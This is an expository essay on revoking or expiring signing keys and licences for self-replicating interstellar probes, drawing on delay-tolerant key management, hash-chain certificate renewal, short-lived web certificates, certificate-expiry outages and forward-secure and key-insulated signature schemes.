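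The method works because all traffic between planets has to pass through a relay, but a thief with a radio dish can send a forged licence straight to a probe at another star. The origin could create a checkpoint by telling probes to accept only licences countersigned by a station in their own planetary system, but the station's key would then need protection too. The slides *Delegated Certificate Validation for Federated Space Public Key Infrastructure* point out that a server that checks certificates for others needs at least as much protection as the authorities it relies on.

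### Sending keys ahead of need

*DTN Security Key Management* (Templin and Burleigh, 2015), by engineers at Boeing and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, starts from the view that the web's methods cannot work in space because they need quick answers. It sets out nine requirements for managing keys in a delay-tolerant network, where each station stores a message until the next link opens. One is that a station must have a key before it needs it, so the authority publishes keys to everyone in advance, each with the date it takes effect.

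The authority can hide any delay by sending new keys early enough. A key meant for use in the year 3000 at a colony 500 light-years away has to leave Earth by 2500. Revocations can't be sent in advance, because nobody knows beforehand when a key will be stolen. Templin and Burleigh accept that timely revocation "may be infeasible" in many delay-tolerant networks, and advise stations to consider how far they can trust a distant correspondent.

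*Architecture for Delay-Tolerant Key Administration* (Burleigh, Horres and colleagues, 2018) turned the requirements into a protocol, DTKA. It replaces the single authority with a group of key agents. To revoke a key, a human operator logs in at one agent, which sends a signed request to the others. Once the agents agree, they put the revocation into a numbered bulletin along with any new keys. An error-correcting code splits the bulletin into pieces, so a receiver can rebuild it even if some are missing.

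In the draft's example, eight agents each send three of the eight pieces, and a receiver needs pieces from at least five agents. Any five agents together send at least seven different pieces, so the receiver can still rebuild the bulletin if three agents are lost or refuse to send. The receiver must count agents as well as pieces, because the first, fourth and seventh agents together hold all eight pieces, and a receiver that counted only pieces would accept a bulletin from those three. If the rebuilt bulletin fails its check, the receiver leaves out each agent's pieces in turn to find the agent that sent bad ones.

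DTKA assumes that the agents can reach each other in less than a second, over a link that rarely fails, so that they can agree on each bulletin. That rules out an agent on the Moon, which is 1.3 light-seconds away. For the probes, all the agents would have to be in one place, such as Earth, and the window for a theft at a colony would still be 210 years.

The protocol also lets the owner of a key replace it by signing the new key with the old one. This saves a journey to the authority, but a thief can do the same and schedule a successor key that only the thief knows. A revocation would have to cancel every key descended from the stolen one.

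### News from a neighbour

Verifiers can also pass revocations to each other through what computer scientists call gossip, where each verifier sends the revocation to a few others, which pass it on in turn. According to *Distributed Attestation Revocation in Self-Sovereign Identity* (2022), the time this takes should grow only with the logarithm of the number of verifiers, since each verifier that has received the revocation helps to spread it.

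*V'CER* (Koisser, Tsudik and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to revoke certificates for satellites and other devices that often lose contact. A certificate authority hashes every valid certificate, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, called the root, remains. It signs the root along with the date. A device proves that its certificate is valid by supplying the other hashes needed to recompute the root, about 20 of them for a million certificates. Revoking a certificate removes it from the calculation, so the root changes and the old proof no longer matches it.

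Two devices that meet compare their roots, and the one with the older root takes the newer one. A dishonest neighbour cannot forge a root, because only the authority can sign one. In simulations where devices were often out of contact, the scheme cut requests to the authority by over 93%, and each device stored less than three kilobytes. The team also ran it on a European Space Agency satellite. They assume that an attacker acts locally and cannot block every link in the network at once.

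Smailes and colleagues see no need for gossip in the Solar System, because engineers can work out in advance when each link will open. Between stars, gossip cannot deliver a revocation sooner than a direct broadcast from Earth, which takes the shortest route, but it can help a probe that missed the broadcast. A probe at the colony 100 light-years away would wait 200 years for Earth to repeat the notice, but could get it from another probe five light-years away in ten. New copies of a probe can also inherit their parent's list of revoked keys, so they never have to ask for old notices.

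### What a probe can conclude from silence

A probe that has received no revocation notice can't tell whether nobody has revoked the key, the notice is still on its way, or someone has blocked it. In *Architecture for a Delay-and-Disruption Tolerant Public-Key Distribution Network (PKDN)*, Viswanathan and Templin (2016) describe this as a choice between availability and consistency, much like a browser's choice between failing open and failing closed. Their proposal lets each application decide and guarantees only that every station will eventually reject a revoked key.

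Their own design passes each certificate through a validator, a station that checks the certificate and records which receivers it went to, so that the station can warn them later. Its record of each sender and receiver pair expires after a fixed time, which must be much longer than three times the longest delay in the network. If the longest delay is 100 years, the records must last much longer than 300 years.

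One objection to regularly broadcasting the whole revocation list is that most receivers would throw away most of what they received. This objection is weaker for probes, because the list would cover a limited number of colonies and one radio broadcast serves every probe in its path. Based on the file sizes in *KeySpace*, a list of 1,000 revoked certificates is 33 kilobytes, which even a link of 100 bits per second could carry in 44 minutes.

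Regular broadcasts also let a probe notice when bulletins stop arriving. DTKA numbers its bulletins, but a receiver can spot a missing one only when a later one arrives, so a jammer who blocks every bulletin leaves no gap in the numbers. If Earth promised a signed bulletin every year, even when there was nothing to revoke, a probe that had missed several in a row would know that something was wrong, though not whether the cause was a jammer, a broken transmitter or a war on Earth.

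If a probe stops copying whenever the bulletins stop, a thief can't hide a revocation by blocking them, but anyone with a transmitter can halt honest copying by jamming them. Probes would also need some allowance for ordinary interruptions like those between Earth and Mars, where the Sun blocks the line of sight for two weeks every 26 months.

Revocation bulletins are always out of date when they arrive. If a bulletin reporting no thefts reaches a colony 100 light-years away today, it shows only that Earth knew of none 100 years ago. Earth's latest news from the colony was already 100 years old then, so probes there can receive every bulletin on time and still be 200 years behind on news of their own neighbours.

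### Who may revoke, and how they might abuse it

Much of this delay disappears if someone close to the thief can revoke the key. If the colony has its own revoking authority, AR and RV are both zero for the probes nearby, and the window shrinks from 210 years to ten. Such an authority would be an interstellar version of the local authorities in *KeySpace*. *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (2026) proposes something similar around Earth, where authorities on the ground push revocations to a repository in orbit as soon as they have them.

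Every new authority has a key that someone can steal. This key should be separate from the colony's licensing key, so that one theft doesn't compromise both. If eight authorities each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of their key in a given century, the chance that at least one does is 34%.

A colony can revoke its own licensing key without any extra authority by using that key to sign a notice saying that nobody should trust it any more. Probes can safely obey the notice even if a thief signed it, because in that case the key really has been stolen. The colony could prepare the notice on the day it creates the key and store it somewhere else, in case a thief destroys the key. This does not help against a colonial government that has turned against Earth, since it would never send the notice.

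Anyone who can revoke a key can also revoke it falsely. A false revocation stops honest copying until the origin learns of it and a replacement certificate arrives. The window formula also gives the length of this stoppage if the replacement is substituted for the revocation. A false notice forged at the colony 100 light-years away would stop copying there for 210 years. A false notice sent from Earth would stop it for ten years, if the authorities on Earth noticed and still controlled the key that signs certificates.

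Templin and Burleigh address this with two requirements. No station should have to trust a single authority without confirmation from others, and no single authority should be able to block a decision by refusing to confirm it. A notice therefore needs signatures from at least two authorities, but not from all of them. The smallest group that meets both conditions is three authorities, any two of which can revoke a key.

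The table compares several rules, assuming that each key has an independent 5% chance of being hijacked in a century, and that a hijacker can both use the key and stop its owner from using it.

| Signatures needed | Chance that hijackers can forge a revocation | Chance that hijackers can block a real one |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of eight | 34% | almost none |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
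| Any five of eight | 0.0015% | 0.04% |
| All eight | almost none | 34% |

In practice the chances are not independent, since keys held in one building or under one government may be compromised together. Spreading the keys out delays revocation, because a probe has to wait until enough signatures arrive. Suppose any two of three authorities can revoke, with one at the colony, one on Earth and one at Proxima. A thief at the colony would have about 200 years or more before a second signature arrived, even though the local authority had signed after ten. If the other two authorities were instead at stars five light-years from the colony, the second signature would arrive after 20 years. That allows four doublings at g = 5, which gives 16 machines instead of 4.4 trillion.

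The origin could also let one nearby authority suspend a key, since a probe that waits loses only time, but require several signatures to revoke it permanently. A suspension at the colony 100 light-years away would have to last at least 210 years to give Earth time to confirm or cancel it. Probes should accept only one suspension of each key from each authority, or a thief who stole one authority's key could renew the suspension forever.

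## Licences that expire instead of being revoked

A revocation protects a probe only if it arrives, so a thief gains by blocking it. If licences expire and the origin has to keep sending new ones, a thief who jams the radio stops the copying. The drawback is that an honest probe also stops copying when a renewal goes missing. The probe also has to know the date, so we assume for now that every probe has a perfect clock showing the origin date.

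### The case against revocation lists

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, argued for this reversal in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998). He thought the ordinary default-valid certificate was not very useful, because the reader always has to check whether someone has revoked it. He preferred one that is "good until the expiration date. Period."

Ronald Rivest argued that whoever acts on a certificate should decide how recent it must be, because that person bears the loss if it is wrong. A guard at a sensitive room may want proof of employment no more than a day old, which a weekly revocation list can't provide. The person at the door should bring the proof, and the simplest proof is a newly issued certificate, which someone who lost their job yesterday can't get.

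If a licence carries its own dates, a probe can check whether it is current without contacting anyone. But if the probe accepts a stale licence, the origin and anyone else who wanted the raw material bear the loss, so the origin should set the maximum licence age when it builds the verifier.

Rivest also proposed a middle stage between valid and expired, in which a certificate is probably still good and a reader with little at stake may accept it. During such a stage, a probe could do repairs and upkeep while it waits for a new licence, but it should not enlarge its factory, since a bigger factory would make copies much faster once a licence arrived.

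Rivest treated stolen keys as a separate problem because an authority doesn't automatically know that a thief has copied a key, whereas an employer knows whom it has dismissed. He suggested that owners announce a theft with a note signed with the stolen key, and that bureaus collect these notes. A bureau would give each key holder a "certificate of health", a dated statement that it had received no evidence of loss or theft. The holder would show this statement along with the ordinary certificate, and the reader could demand a more recent statement.

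Requiring a certificate of health replaces news of a theft with another document that must be renewed. But the bureau issuing it knows only about thefts that have been reported to it, so a certificate from Earth would be as out of date on arrival as a revocation bulletin.

In *Certificate Revocation and Certificate Update*, Naor and Nissim (1998) considered short-term certificates that an authority reissues instead of revoking, and described a way to update all of them with one common message. This method would suit an origin that broadcasts to its probes by radio.

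### Renewing a certificate with a chain of hashes

Reissuing certificates can mean a great deal of signing. Silvio Micali, also at MIT, had proposed a cheaper method in 1996, and later described it in detail in NIST's *1st Annual PKI Research Workshop* under the name NOVOMODO. It uses a hash function H whose output is 20 bytes long and which nobody can practically run backwards. To issue a certificate that lasts n periods, the authority

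1. picks a random secret X₀;
2. hashes it n times, so that X₁ = H(X₀), X₂ = H(X₁) and so on up to Xₙ;
3. writes Xₙ into the certificate, signs the certificate and keeps the other values secret;
4. publishes Xₙ₋ᵢ in period i if it still trusts the key.

In period i the verifier hashes the published value i times and checks that the result is Xₙ. Micali's main example has 365 periods of one day each.

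A smaller example has four periods and a toy hash function that squares a number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 97. If the secret is 12, the chain runs 12, 48, 74, 45, 86, and the authority writes 86 into the certificate.

| Period | Authority publishes | Verifier computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 → 86 |
| 2 | 74 | 74 → 45 → 86 |
| 3 | 48 | 48 → 74 → 45 → 86 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 → 48 → 74 → 45 → 86 |

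If the authority stops trusting the key after period 1, it publishes nothing more from the chain. A thief who wants to renew the certificate for period 2 must find a number whose hash is 45. In the toy version the thief can try all 97 possibilities, but there are about 10⁴⁸ possible 20-byte values.

Micali added a second secret, Y₀, whose hash also appears in the certificate. Publishing Y₀ revokes the certificate for good. He also described a second chain that lets an authority suspend a certificate for one period and reinstate it in the next. His example was a music shop that charges by the day and switches each customer's certificate on or off. For probes, a suspension value would show that the origin had stopped the copying on purpose, which silence alone cannot show.

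A link of 100 bits per second carries one value in 1.6 seconds, and the origin could repeat it continuously for years, so a jammer would have to block every repetition. A probe that missed earlier renewals needs only the latest value, since hashing it produces all the earlier ones. For the same reason, each colony needs its own chain. If the colonies shared one, a value timed to reach the colony 100 light-years away on the right day would pass Proxima 96 years early and renew Proxima's certificate for all that time.

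The method also limits what a burglar can do. When an authority revokes a certificate, it deletes the unused chain values, so someone who breaks into its vault later cannot bring the certificate back. The vault still contains the secrets for every certificate in force, so a burglar could keep renewing one of those until its final expiry date, even after the authority wanted to stop, although Micali writes that the worst a burglar can do is revoke good certificates. Even so, the station that sends renewals over the centuries would need only these secrets. The origin could keep its signing key somewhere else, so a theft at the station would not let anyone certify a new key.

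### Shorter lifetimes on the web

*Towards Short-Lived Certificates* (Topalovic, Saeta et al., 2012) proposed certificates that last four days, about as long as browsers then kept an OCSP answer. Browsers already refused expired certificates, so visitors needed no new software. The website would collect a new certificate every day, and if one attempt failed, the previous day's certificate would still be valid for a few days.

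In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made six-day certificates, which last 160 hours, available to all its users. According to its *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, a stolen key could previously remain useful for up to 90 days because many programs miss revocations. The short certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt does not plan to make them the default. As of July 2026, its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* still described the vast majority of its certificates as lasting 90 days.

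The rest of the industry is also shortening certificate lifetimes, but more slowly. Its first common rules allowed 60 months and scheduled a cut to 39. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) lowered the limit to 825 days, and Ristić (2025), in *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days*, recalls that Apple forced certificate authorities down to 398 days in 2020 after they had refused to make the cut voluntarily.

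The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) then set three further cuts. No member voted against them, though five certificate authorities abstained. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029 (*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era*, 2025). Ristić explains the 47 days as a monthly renewal with some time to spare for fixing problems. Let's Encrypt plans to reach 45 days in February 2028.

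The ballot argues that revocation works only if several parties act in time, while browsers enforce expiry dates on their own. It calls this enforcement "incredibly reliable" but gives no figures. Topalovic and colleagues point out that users may still click through a browser's warning about an expired certificate. The makers of a probe can leave out any way to override the check.

### Dating a licence for its arrival

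A certificate reaches a website in a fraction of a second, so its lifetime can start when the authority signs it. A licence sent to a colony 100 light-years away is 100 years old when it arrives. If it has a 50-year lifetime that starts at signing, it expires halfway there.

The origin has to post-date each licence. The not-before date should be the planned arrival, and the expiry date should be L years later. With L = 50, a licence that Earth signs in the year 3000 for a colony 100 light years away would be valid from 3100 to 3150. If the window instead started at signing and lasted 150 years, the same licence would work for 146 years at Proxima.

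A licence put on board a probe at launch has to be dated from a forecast of when the probe will arrive. A probe that leaves Earth in year 0 at a tenth of light speed should reach a star 100 light-years away in year 1000. Earth could put a licence on board for the years 1000 to 1050, but the decision to grant it would be a thousand years old when the probe used it. If the probe flew 5% slower than planned, it would arrive in year 1053, after the licence had expired.

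A licence sent by radio in year 900 would arrive at the same time as the probe and reflect nine more centuries of news. When sending it, Earth would also have the probe's position reports up to year 818, so it could correct the licence's dates. A series of licences for consecutive windows would be safer still, since a late probe could use the next one.

Post-dating licences weakens a safeguard that works on the web. Topalovic and colleagues suggested building the authority's signing hardware so that it never signs a certificate valid more than a few days into the future. An intruder who uses the machine once but can't copy the key then gets only certificates that soon expire. A machine that signs for a colony 100 light-years away has to sign a century ahead. Its makers could still restrict it to windows that start 100 years after the day of signing and last L years, so that a single intrusion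 would yield licences for only one window.

### One stolen key under three rules

Suppose a thief at the colony 100 light-years away copies the colony's signing key in year 0, on the first day of a certificate valid for 50 years. How long nearby probes accept the thief's licences depends on how the origin manages the certificate.

**Delivered revocation.** As before, the authority on Earth notices the theft by year 110 and its revocation arrives in year 210. If a jammer blocks the message, the exposure continues past year 210.

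Under a fixed term, the origin certifies each key for one 50-year window and never renews it. A thief's licences stop working by the end of the window, even if nobody has noticed the theft. If the theft happens on a random day in the window, the thief can use the key for 25 years on average. The verifier must check that the colony's certificate covers the day of copying, because a thief can write any signing date on a licence.

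With automatic renewal, the origin keeps sending new certificates for the same key until it has a reason to stop, and it has no reason until year 110. A certificate sent from Earth just before then arrives in year 210 and remains valid until year 260.

The table gives the longest exposure, in years, of probes beside the thief at each of the three colonies, with L = 50 and D = 10.

| Colony | Delivered revocation, 2d + D | Fixed term, L | Automatic renewal, 2d + D + L |
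|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years | 18.4 | 50 | 68.4 |
| 100 light-years | 210 | 50 | 260 |
| 500 light-years | 1,010 | 50 | 1,060 |

If machines copy themselves every five years, one machine can become 1,024 in 50 years, 4.4 trillion in 210 years and 4,500 trillion in 260 years. The larger numbers are again upper limits.

Automatic renewal always takes L years longer to end the exposure than a revocation that gets through, but the thief can't extend the exposure by jamming. An origin that uses both methods ends the exposure in year 210 if the revocation notice arrives and by year 260 if it doesn't.

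Under either method, the origin has to find out about the theft, which takes 110 of those years. Automatic renewal only removes the need to warn the probes. With a fixed term, the origin doesn't need to discover the theft or warn the probes, because the key expires on schedule even if everyone on Earth believes it is safe.

A fixed term of 50 years does worse than revocation for nearby colonies. The two perform equally well when 2d + D = L, which here is at 20 light-years. The origin can give colonies closer than that shorter terms and also send them revocations.

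Renewals from a nearby authority also help. If an authority at the colony issues them and notices the theft within ten years, the exposure under automatic renewal drops from 260 years to 60. With a ten-year window, it drops to 20 years.

### Keys for the next term

When a licence expires, the colony's honest copying stops along with the thief's unless the colony has a new key ready. The colony has to create the key, send the public half to Earth and wait for the certificate. At 100 light-years this takes 200 years, so a key for the year 3300 must exist by 3100. With 50-year terms, the colony always has four future keys in storage besides the one in use. A colony 500 light-years away has 20 and must guard each one for a thousand years before using it.

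A thief who breaks into the store can take those keys too. Earth goes on certifying successors until year 110, and the last certificate it sends could be valid until year 260. In that case, the fixed term is no better than automatic renewal. The same is true if the colony's government turns against Earth, since it holds all the keys from the beginning.

Topalovic and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem. An authority can sign certificates in batches and keep its signing key offline. Larger batches save work, but they leave more signed certificates on a connected server where someone could steal them.

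The colony can spread the risk by keeping each future key in a different place under different guards, so that one break-in exposes the key for only one term. Earth could also create the keys itself and send the secret halves in encrypted form just before the colony needs them, which shortens the wait to one crossing. But the colony would need a secret key to decrypt them, and a thief with that key could read every delivery until Earth stopped sending, so the exposure could again last until year 260.

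A successor's certificate also has to arrive. If it doesn't, the colony has a perfectly good key that no probe will accept.

### Outages caused by expired certificates

Systems that fail closed at expiry have caused large outages on Earth. In one, the British mobile operator O2 lost its data services at 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018. The outage affected all 25 million of its direct customers, along with those of smaller operators that use its network. It lasted almost 23 hours, according to the regulator Ofcom's report, *O2 network outage* (2019).

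The cause was a certificate in software that O2 had bought from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson to keep track of phones' connections. Ericsson had written the certificate into the program, which failed when the certificate expired. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) identified two faulty versions of the software and reported affected customers in several countries. Daffron and Quantrill, in a blog post from the University of Cambridge, counted more than 11 countries.

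Finding a fix took about 12 hours. Ofcom concluded that O2 had done everything it reasonably could, because nobody had told it about the certificate and its tests were not designed to find such a fault. bit-tech's *Ericsson certificate expiry downs mobile data networks* passed on reports from engineers that the expired certificate also blocked remote repair, so someone had to visit each system. If a probe had the same fault, nobody could visit it. A lapsed licence should therefore stop only copying, and the probe's receiver, verifier and repair machinery should work without a licence.

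Mozilla signs Firefox add-ons, which are small programs that extend the browser, using an intermediate certificate. That certificate expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019, and almost all add-ons stopped working for millions of users. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) write in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* that Mozilla had already generated a replacement certificate and planned to deploy it.

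After an earlier incident, Mozilla's staff had switched off the date check for one kind of certificate, which left them confused about whether Firefox still checked the dates of intermediate certificates. *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) reports that Mozilla's test plan did not include certificate expiry or the browser's behaviour on future dates. According to *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), the failure spread gradually because Firefox checked add-ons only about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user.

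A probe's makers can run that missing test before launch, but not afterwards. They can set an identical verifier's clock forward through every expiry date for the next several thousand years, with and without renewals, and watch what it does. If a probe 100 light-years away stops because of a mistake in its licence, it waits at least 200 years for a correction. If licences go out on a regular schedule rather than on request, the next one may restart the probe much sooner.

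A mistaken stop also harms a probe less than it harmed O2. A 200-year stoppage would be 4% of the 5,000 years that Freitas hoped a factory might last. The loss becomes serious only if renewals never resume.

### Choosing the length of the window

Web engineers allow for failed renewals by renewing early. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* advises websites to renew about two-thirds of the way through a certificate's lifetime. A six-day certificate then has 53 hours left, much longer than Let's Encrypt's halt in May 2026, which lasted about two and a half hours according to Encryption Consulting. By the same rule, a 50-year licence should have a replacement by its 33rd year, which leaves 17 years to recover if renewal fails.

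More frequent renewals give a larger margin. If a new certificate arrives every P years and each is valid for L years, the probe will survive any interruption shorter than L − P. The table uses P = 5 for the colony at 100 light-years. Its last column applies to automatic renewal. The number of machines is based on a copying time of five years.

| L in years | Fixed term: exposure ends by year | Machines by then | Automatic renewal: exposure ends by year | Interruption survived, in years |
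|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 220 | 5 |
| 25 | 25 | 32 | 235 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,024 | 260 | 45 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 million | 310 | 95 |
| 200 | 200 | 1.1 trillion | 410 | 195 |

Under automatic renewal, lengthening the window from 50 years to 100 increases the exposure at this distance by only about a fifth and more than doubles the interruption that honest probes can survive. At Proxima, the same change would lengthen the exposure from 68 years to 118. Under a fixed term, doubling L squares the number of machines a thief can make, so the origin has good reason to keep the term short.

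With a fixed term, the origin can instead get its safety margin by sending each successor certificate m years before the colony needs it. The not-before date prevents anyone from using the certificate early. An interruption shorter than m years then does no harm, however short the terms are. With ten-year terms and m = 50, a thief who takes only the current key can use it for ten years at most. But the colony must create its keys 250 years ahead and store 25 of them, and a thief who takes them all could have valid certificates until year 270.

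Random losses need only a small margin. Suppose each renewal has an independent 10% chance of being lost. With L = 10 and a renewal every five years, the probe stops if two in a row fail, which has about a 16% chance of happening in a century. With L = 25, it stops only after five failures in a row, and the chance drops to about one in 7,000. These figures don't cover a long interruption at the source, such as a war or a broken transmitter on Earth, which would stop every renewal at once. Nobody has run an interstellar transmitter for centuries, so the longest silence the origin should plan for is a guess.

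The safe length of a licence also depends on copying time. A Freitas factory that needs 500 years to build one probe would use ten 50-year licences in a row. If one fails to arrive, the factory should pause and keep the half-built copy. If the probe also checks its licence before launch, a thief with one colony's key can't complete a single copy, even under automatic renewal with a 200-year window, because the exposure ends in year 410, before the 500-year build is finished. Slow machines can therefore have long windows. Machines that copy themselves in five years need terms of a few decades at most, and their makers must accept that a long silence from Earth will stop them.

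## What expiry cannot do when the thief can sign new licences

A fixed term stops a thief who has stolen a colony's key, because the origin wrote the term into the colony's certificate and the thief can't alter it. The origin's own key has no certificate above it, so someone who copies that key can put any dates on a licence and make every forged licence unexpired when a probe reads it.

The thief could also sign 10,000 years of licences on the day of the theft and never use the key again. If each licence lasts 50 years, one probe needs 200 of them. At about 200 bytes each, they total 40 kilobytes, which a link of 100 bits per second carries in under an hour. To counter this, the origin would have to get the probes to stop trusting the key itself.

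### A cap on the length of a licence

The makers can build the verifier to refuse any licence valid for more than, say, 50 years. *RFC 9345*, an internet standard from 2023, sets a similar limit for delegated credentials, which are short-lived keys that let another server answer on a website's behalf. Nobody can revoke a stolen credential without revoking the website's whole certificate, so credentials last at most seven days unless a more specific standard sets another limit.

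The cap on licence length works on the web because the thief has a credential but not the key that issues credentials. A thief with the origin's key can sign 200 short licences instead of one long one. The cap is still worth having because it limits the damage when a clerk mistypes a date or an intruder gets a single signature out of the signing machine.

### Forward-secure signatures protect the past

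In 1997 Ross Anderson proposed changing the secret key at regular intervals while keeping the public key the same. The signer computes each new secret key from the previous one, using a calculation that nobody can run backwards, and then erases the old key. Bellare and Miner published the first full design in 1999, and Krawczyk showed in *Simple Forward-Secure Signatures From Any Signature Scheme* (2001) how to build such a scheme from any ordinary signature scheme.

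With the Schnorr keys described earlier, a version of Krawczyk's method starts from a random seed S₀. The origin runs through all the periods once, computing each period's key pair, and signs a certificate for every public key with a master key. It then destroys the master key and everything secret except S₀. At the start of period i, the signer

1. computes the signing key xᵢ = H("key", Sᵢ₋₁);
2. computes the next seed Sᵢ = H("seed", Sᵢ₋₁);
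3. erases Sᵢ₋₁ and the previous signing key;
4. signs with xᵢ until the period ends, attaching the certificate for that period's public key.

A thief who breaks in during period i finds xᵢ and Sᵢ and can compute every later key from them. To sign for an earlier period, the thief would have to reverse the hash function. The certificates take up more space as the number of periods grows, but they aren't secret.

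Cardano, a blockchain, uses signatures of this kind. Its shared ledger is extended by many computers that add signed blocks of records, and a thief with an old key might try to rewrite its history. Cardano's signers change their secret every 36 hours and erase the previous one. Cardano's *posterior corruption* explains that this prevents someone who later buys an old key from using it to sign historic blocks.

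Anderson (2002), in *Two Remarks on Public Key Cryptology*, accepts that under newer definitions his idea mainly provides "backward" security, since it protects what came before the theft. A probe has less use for this protection, because it refuses expired licences whoever signed them, and a thief who takes the origin's key wants to sign new ones.

Forward security does help with licences already on their way. Suppose the origin's key is stolen in 2700. Five centuries of honest licences, all signed with that key, are then travelling by radio to the colony 500 light-years away. The origin might tell probes to accept only licences signed before 2700, but with an ordinary key the thief can backdate a forgery to 2699. Forward-secure signatures prevent this because the thief can't sign for periods before the theft.

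A probe that received a licence directly could judge it by its arrival date instead, because anything that arrives before 3200 must have left Earth before 2700. Forward security extends the same test to a licence that arrives later from a neighbour. Either way, the probe must learn of the theft from a message the thief can't contradict, so the origin would need a separate key for announcing thefts.

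### A helper that protects the future

To protect later periods, the signer must depend on something that the thief doesn't get. *Strong Key-Insulated Signature Schemes* (Dodis, Katz and colleagues, 2003) splits the work between an exposed device that signs and a physically secure helper that contributes to each new key. The simplest version resembles the colony certificates. For each period the helper makes a new key pair, signs the public key together with the period number and hands both keys to the signer. Without the number, a thief could reuse one period's certificate in another.

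A second version derives the keys from a polynomial. In a toy example with arithmetic modulo 97, the key for period i is 12 + 5i + 3i². The signer starts with the 12 and the helper keeps the 5 and the 3. To move from period i to period j, the helper sends 5(j − i) + 3(j² − i²), and the signer adds this to its current key to get the new key, then erases the old one.

| Period | Signer's key | Helper sends for the next period |
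|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 14 |
| 2 | 34 | 20 |
| 3 | 54 | 26 |
| 4 | 80 | 32 |

Someone who steals the keys for periods 1 and 2 learns nothing about the key for period 3, because for every possible period 3 key from 0 to 96, some polynomial of this form fits that key and both stolen ones. A thief with three keys can work out the whole polynomial, so protecting against more thefts requires more terms. The helper can't sign alone because it doesn't know the 12. The real scheme uses two polynomials and very large numbers, and a verifier can work out the public key for any period from the scheme's public key.

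A thief who steals the secrets of both the signer and the helper can sign for every period, even if the thefts happen centuries apart. In *SiBIR*, Itkis and Reyzin (2002) removed much of this weakness with a refresh, in which the signer and the helper replace their secrets with new ones that work together. A secret stolen from one before a refresh doesn't work with a secret stolen from the other afterwards. Itkis and Reyzin called this kind of scheme intrusion-resilient. If a thief steals both secrets with no refresh in between, the thief can sign for later periods but not earlier ones.

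| Method | Thief takes only the signer's secret in period i | Thief takes only the helper's secret | Thief takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key | every period | no helper | no helper |
| Forward-secure | period i and later | no helper | no helper |
| Key-insulated, strong version | period i | nothing | every period |
| Intrusion-resilient | period i | nothing | period i and later, or only period i if a refresh came between |

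Itkis and Reyzin suggested that their scheme could make revocation unnecessary when websites prove their identity. If each period is shorter than the time a revocation takes, which is typically a day, the website is trustworthy again before news of the theft could spread. The argument is stronger for distant probes. Revoking a key stolen at the colony 100 light-years away takes 210 years, so even a 50-year period ends long before the revocation arrives.

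If the helper is on Earth and broadcasts its updates to the colony, a thief who has copied the signer's key can also receive each update and combine it with the stolen key. Itkis and Reyzin treat every later period as compromised if the thief intercepts an unbroken series of updates and refreshes. The colony should therefore have its own helper, kept in a different place from the signer and under different guards. That doesn't protect Earth from a colonial government that controls both the signer and the helper.

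For the origin's own key, the signer could be the station that prepares licences for transmission, and the helper could be a vault elsewhere on Earth. *ProSiBIR* (Atzemoglou and Malkin, 2007) extends the intrusion-resilient model to several signers and several helpers, so the origin could split the helper secret among several vaults. But as long as these secrets exist, someone who collects enough of them can sign licences for future periods.

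### Erasing old keys

All these schemes depend on the signer erasing its old secrets. *Pivot* (2026) splits a secret key among several servers and regularly replaces the shares. If old shares stayed on disk, an attacker could break into one server per period, collect enough shares from the same period and rebuild the master key. The servers therefore erase their old shares, but only after accepting the new ones.

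Backups can undo an erasure, because a signer that crashes may restart from a copy that contains an old secret. Lie and Marsh (2026), in *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains*, require signers whose keys change with use to prevent or detect such a return to an earlier state. If a signer isn't sure which secrets it has used, they would rather it lose some of its ability to sign than risk reusing one. Under this rule, a single accident could leave an origin unable to license a colony for a whole period. Nobody at the colony could check that the origin had erased anything, either.

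### Keys tied to the calendar

Epoch keys apply the idea of separate periods to the dates on which probes may use a licence. The makers divide the calendar into fixed stretches called epochs and give each epoch its own signing key. Suppose epochs last 100 years, counted from the year 2000, so that epoch 11 runs from 3000 to 3100. When a licence arrives, the verifier

1. reads the epoch number n in the licence and looks up the public key for that epoch;
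2. checks the signature with that key;
3. checks that the licence's not-before and expiry dates both fall within epoch n;
4. works out the present epoch from its clock, and refuses the licence unless the answer is n and today lies between the two dates.

The third check stops someone who has stolen the key for epoch 11 from writing a licence for the year 3500. The fourth check's calculation is a division. Cardano numbers its time slots and groups them into signing periods of 129,600 slots. *Node's operational certificate and KES period (stake pools)*, a guide by IOHK, the company that develops Cardano, gives an example in which the current slot is 8,520,857. Dividing by 129,600 and dropping the remainder gives period 65.

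Because licences are post-dated, the origin can finish signing with a key long before its epoch begins. A licence for use between 3000 and 3100 at the colony 500 light-years away must leave Earth between 2500 and 2600. The origin can destroy that key in 2600, 400 years before the epoch begins.

| Colony | Licences for 3000 to 3100 leave Earth | Origin can destroy the key |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years | from late 2995 to late 3095 | about 96 years after the epoch opens |
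| 100 light-years | from 2900 to 3000 | as the epoch opens |
| 500 light-years | from 2500 to 2600 | 400 years before the epoch opens |

A thief who copies the most distant colony's key in 2550 can deliver forged licences there from 3050, and the probes will refuse them from 3100. In those 50 years, one machine can become 1,024 if each copy takes five years. A thief who breaks in after 2600 finds no key for that epoch.

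Such a thief would have been too late anyway, since a licence sent from Earth in 2601 reaches the colony in 3101. Destroying the key protects probes whose slow clocks still show a date before 3100, and any probes nearer Earth that would accept the same key. If Proxima's verifiers accepted it and the origin had kept it, a thief who stole it in 2700 could send forged licences for epoch 11 there until late 3095.

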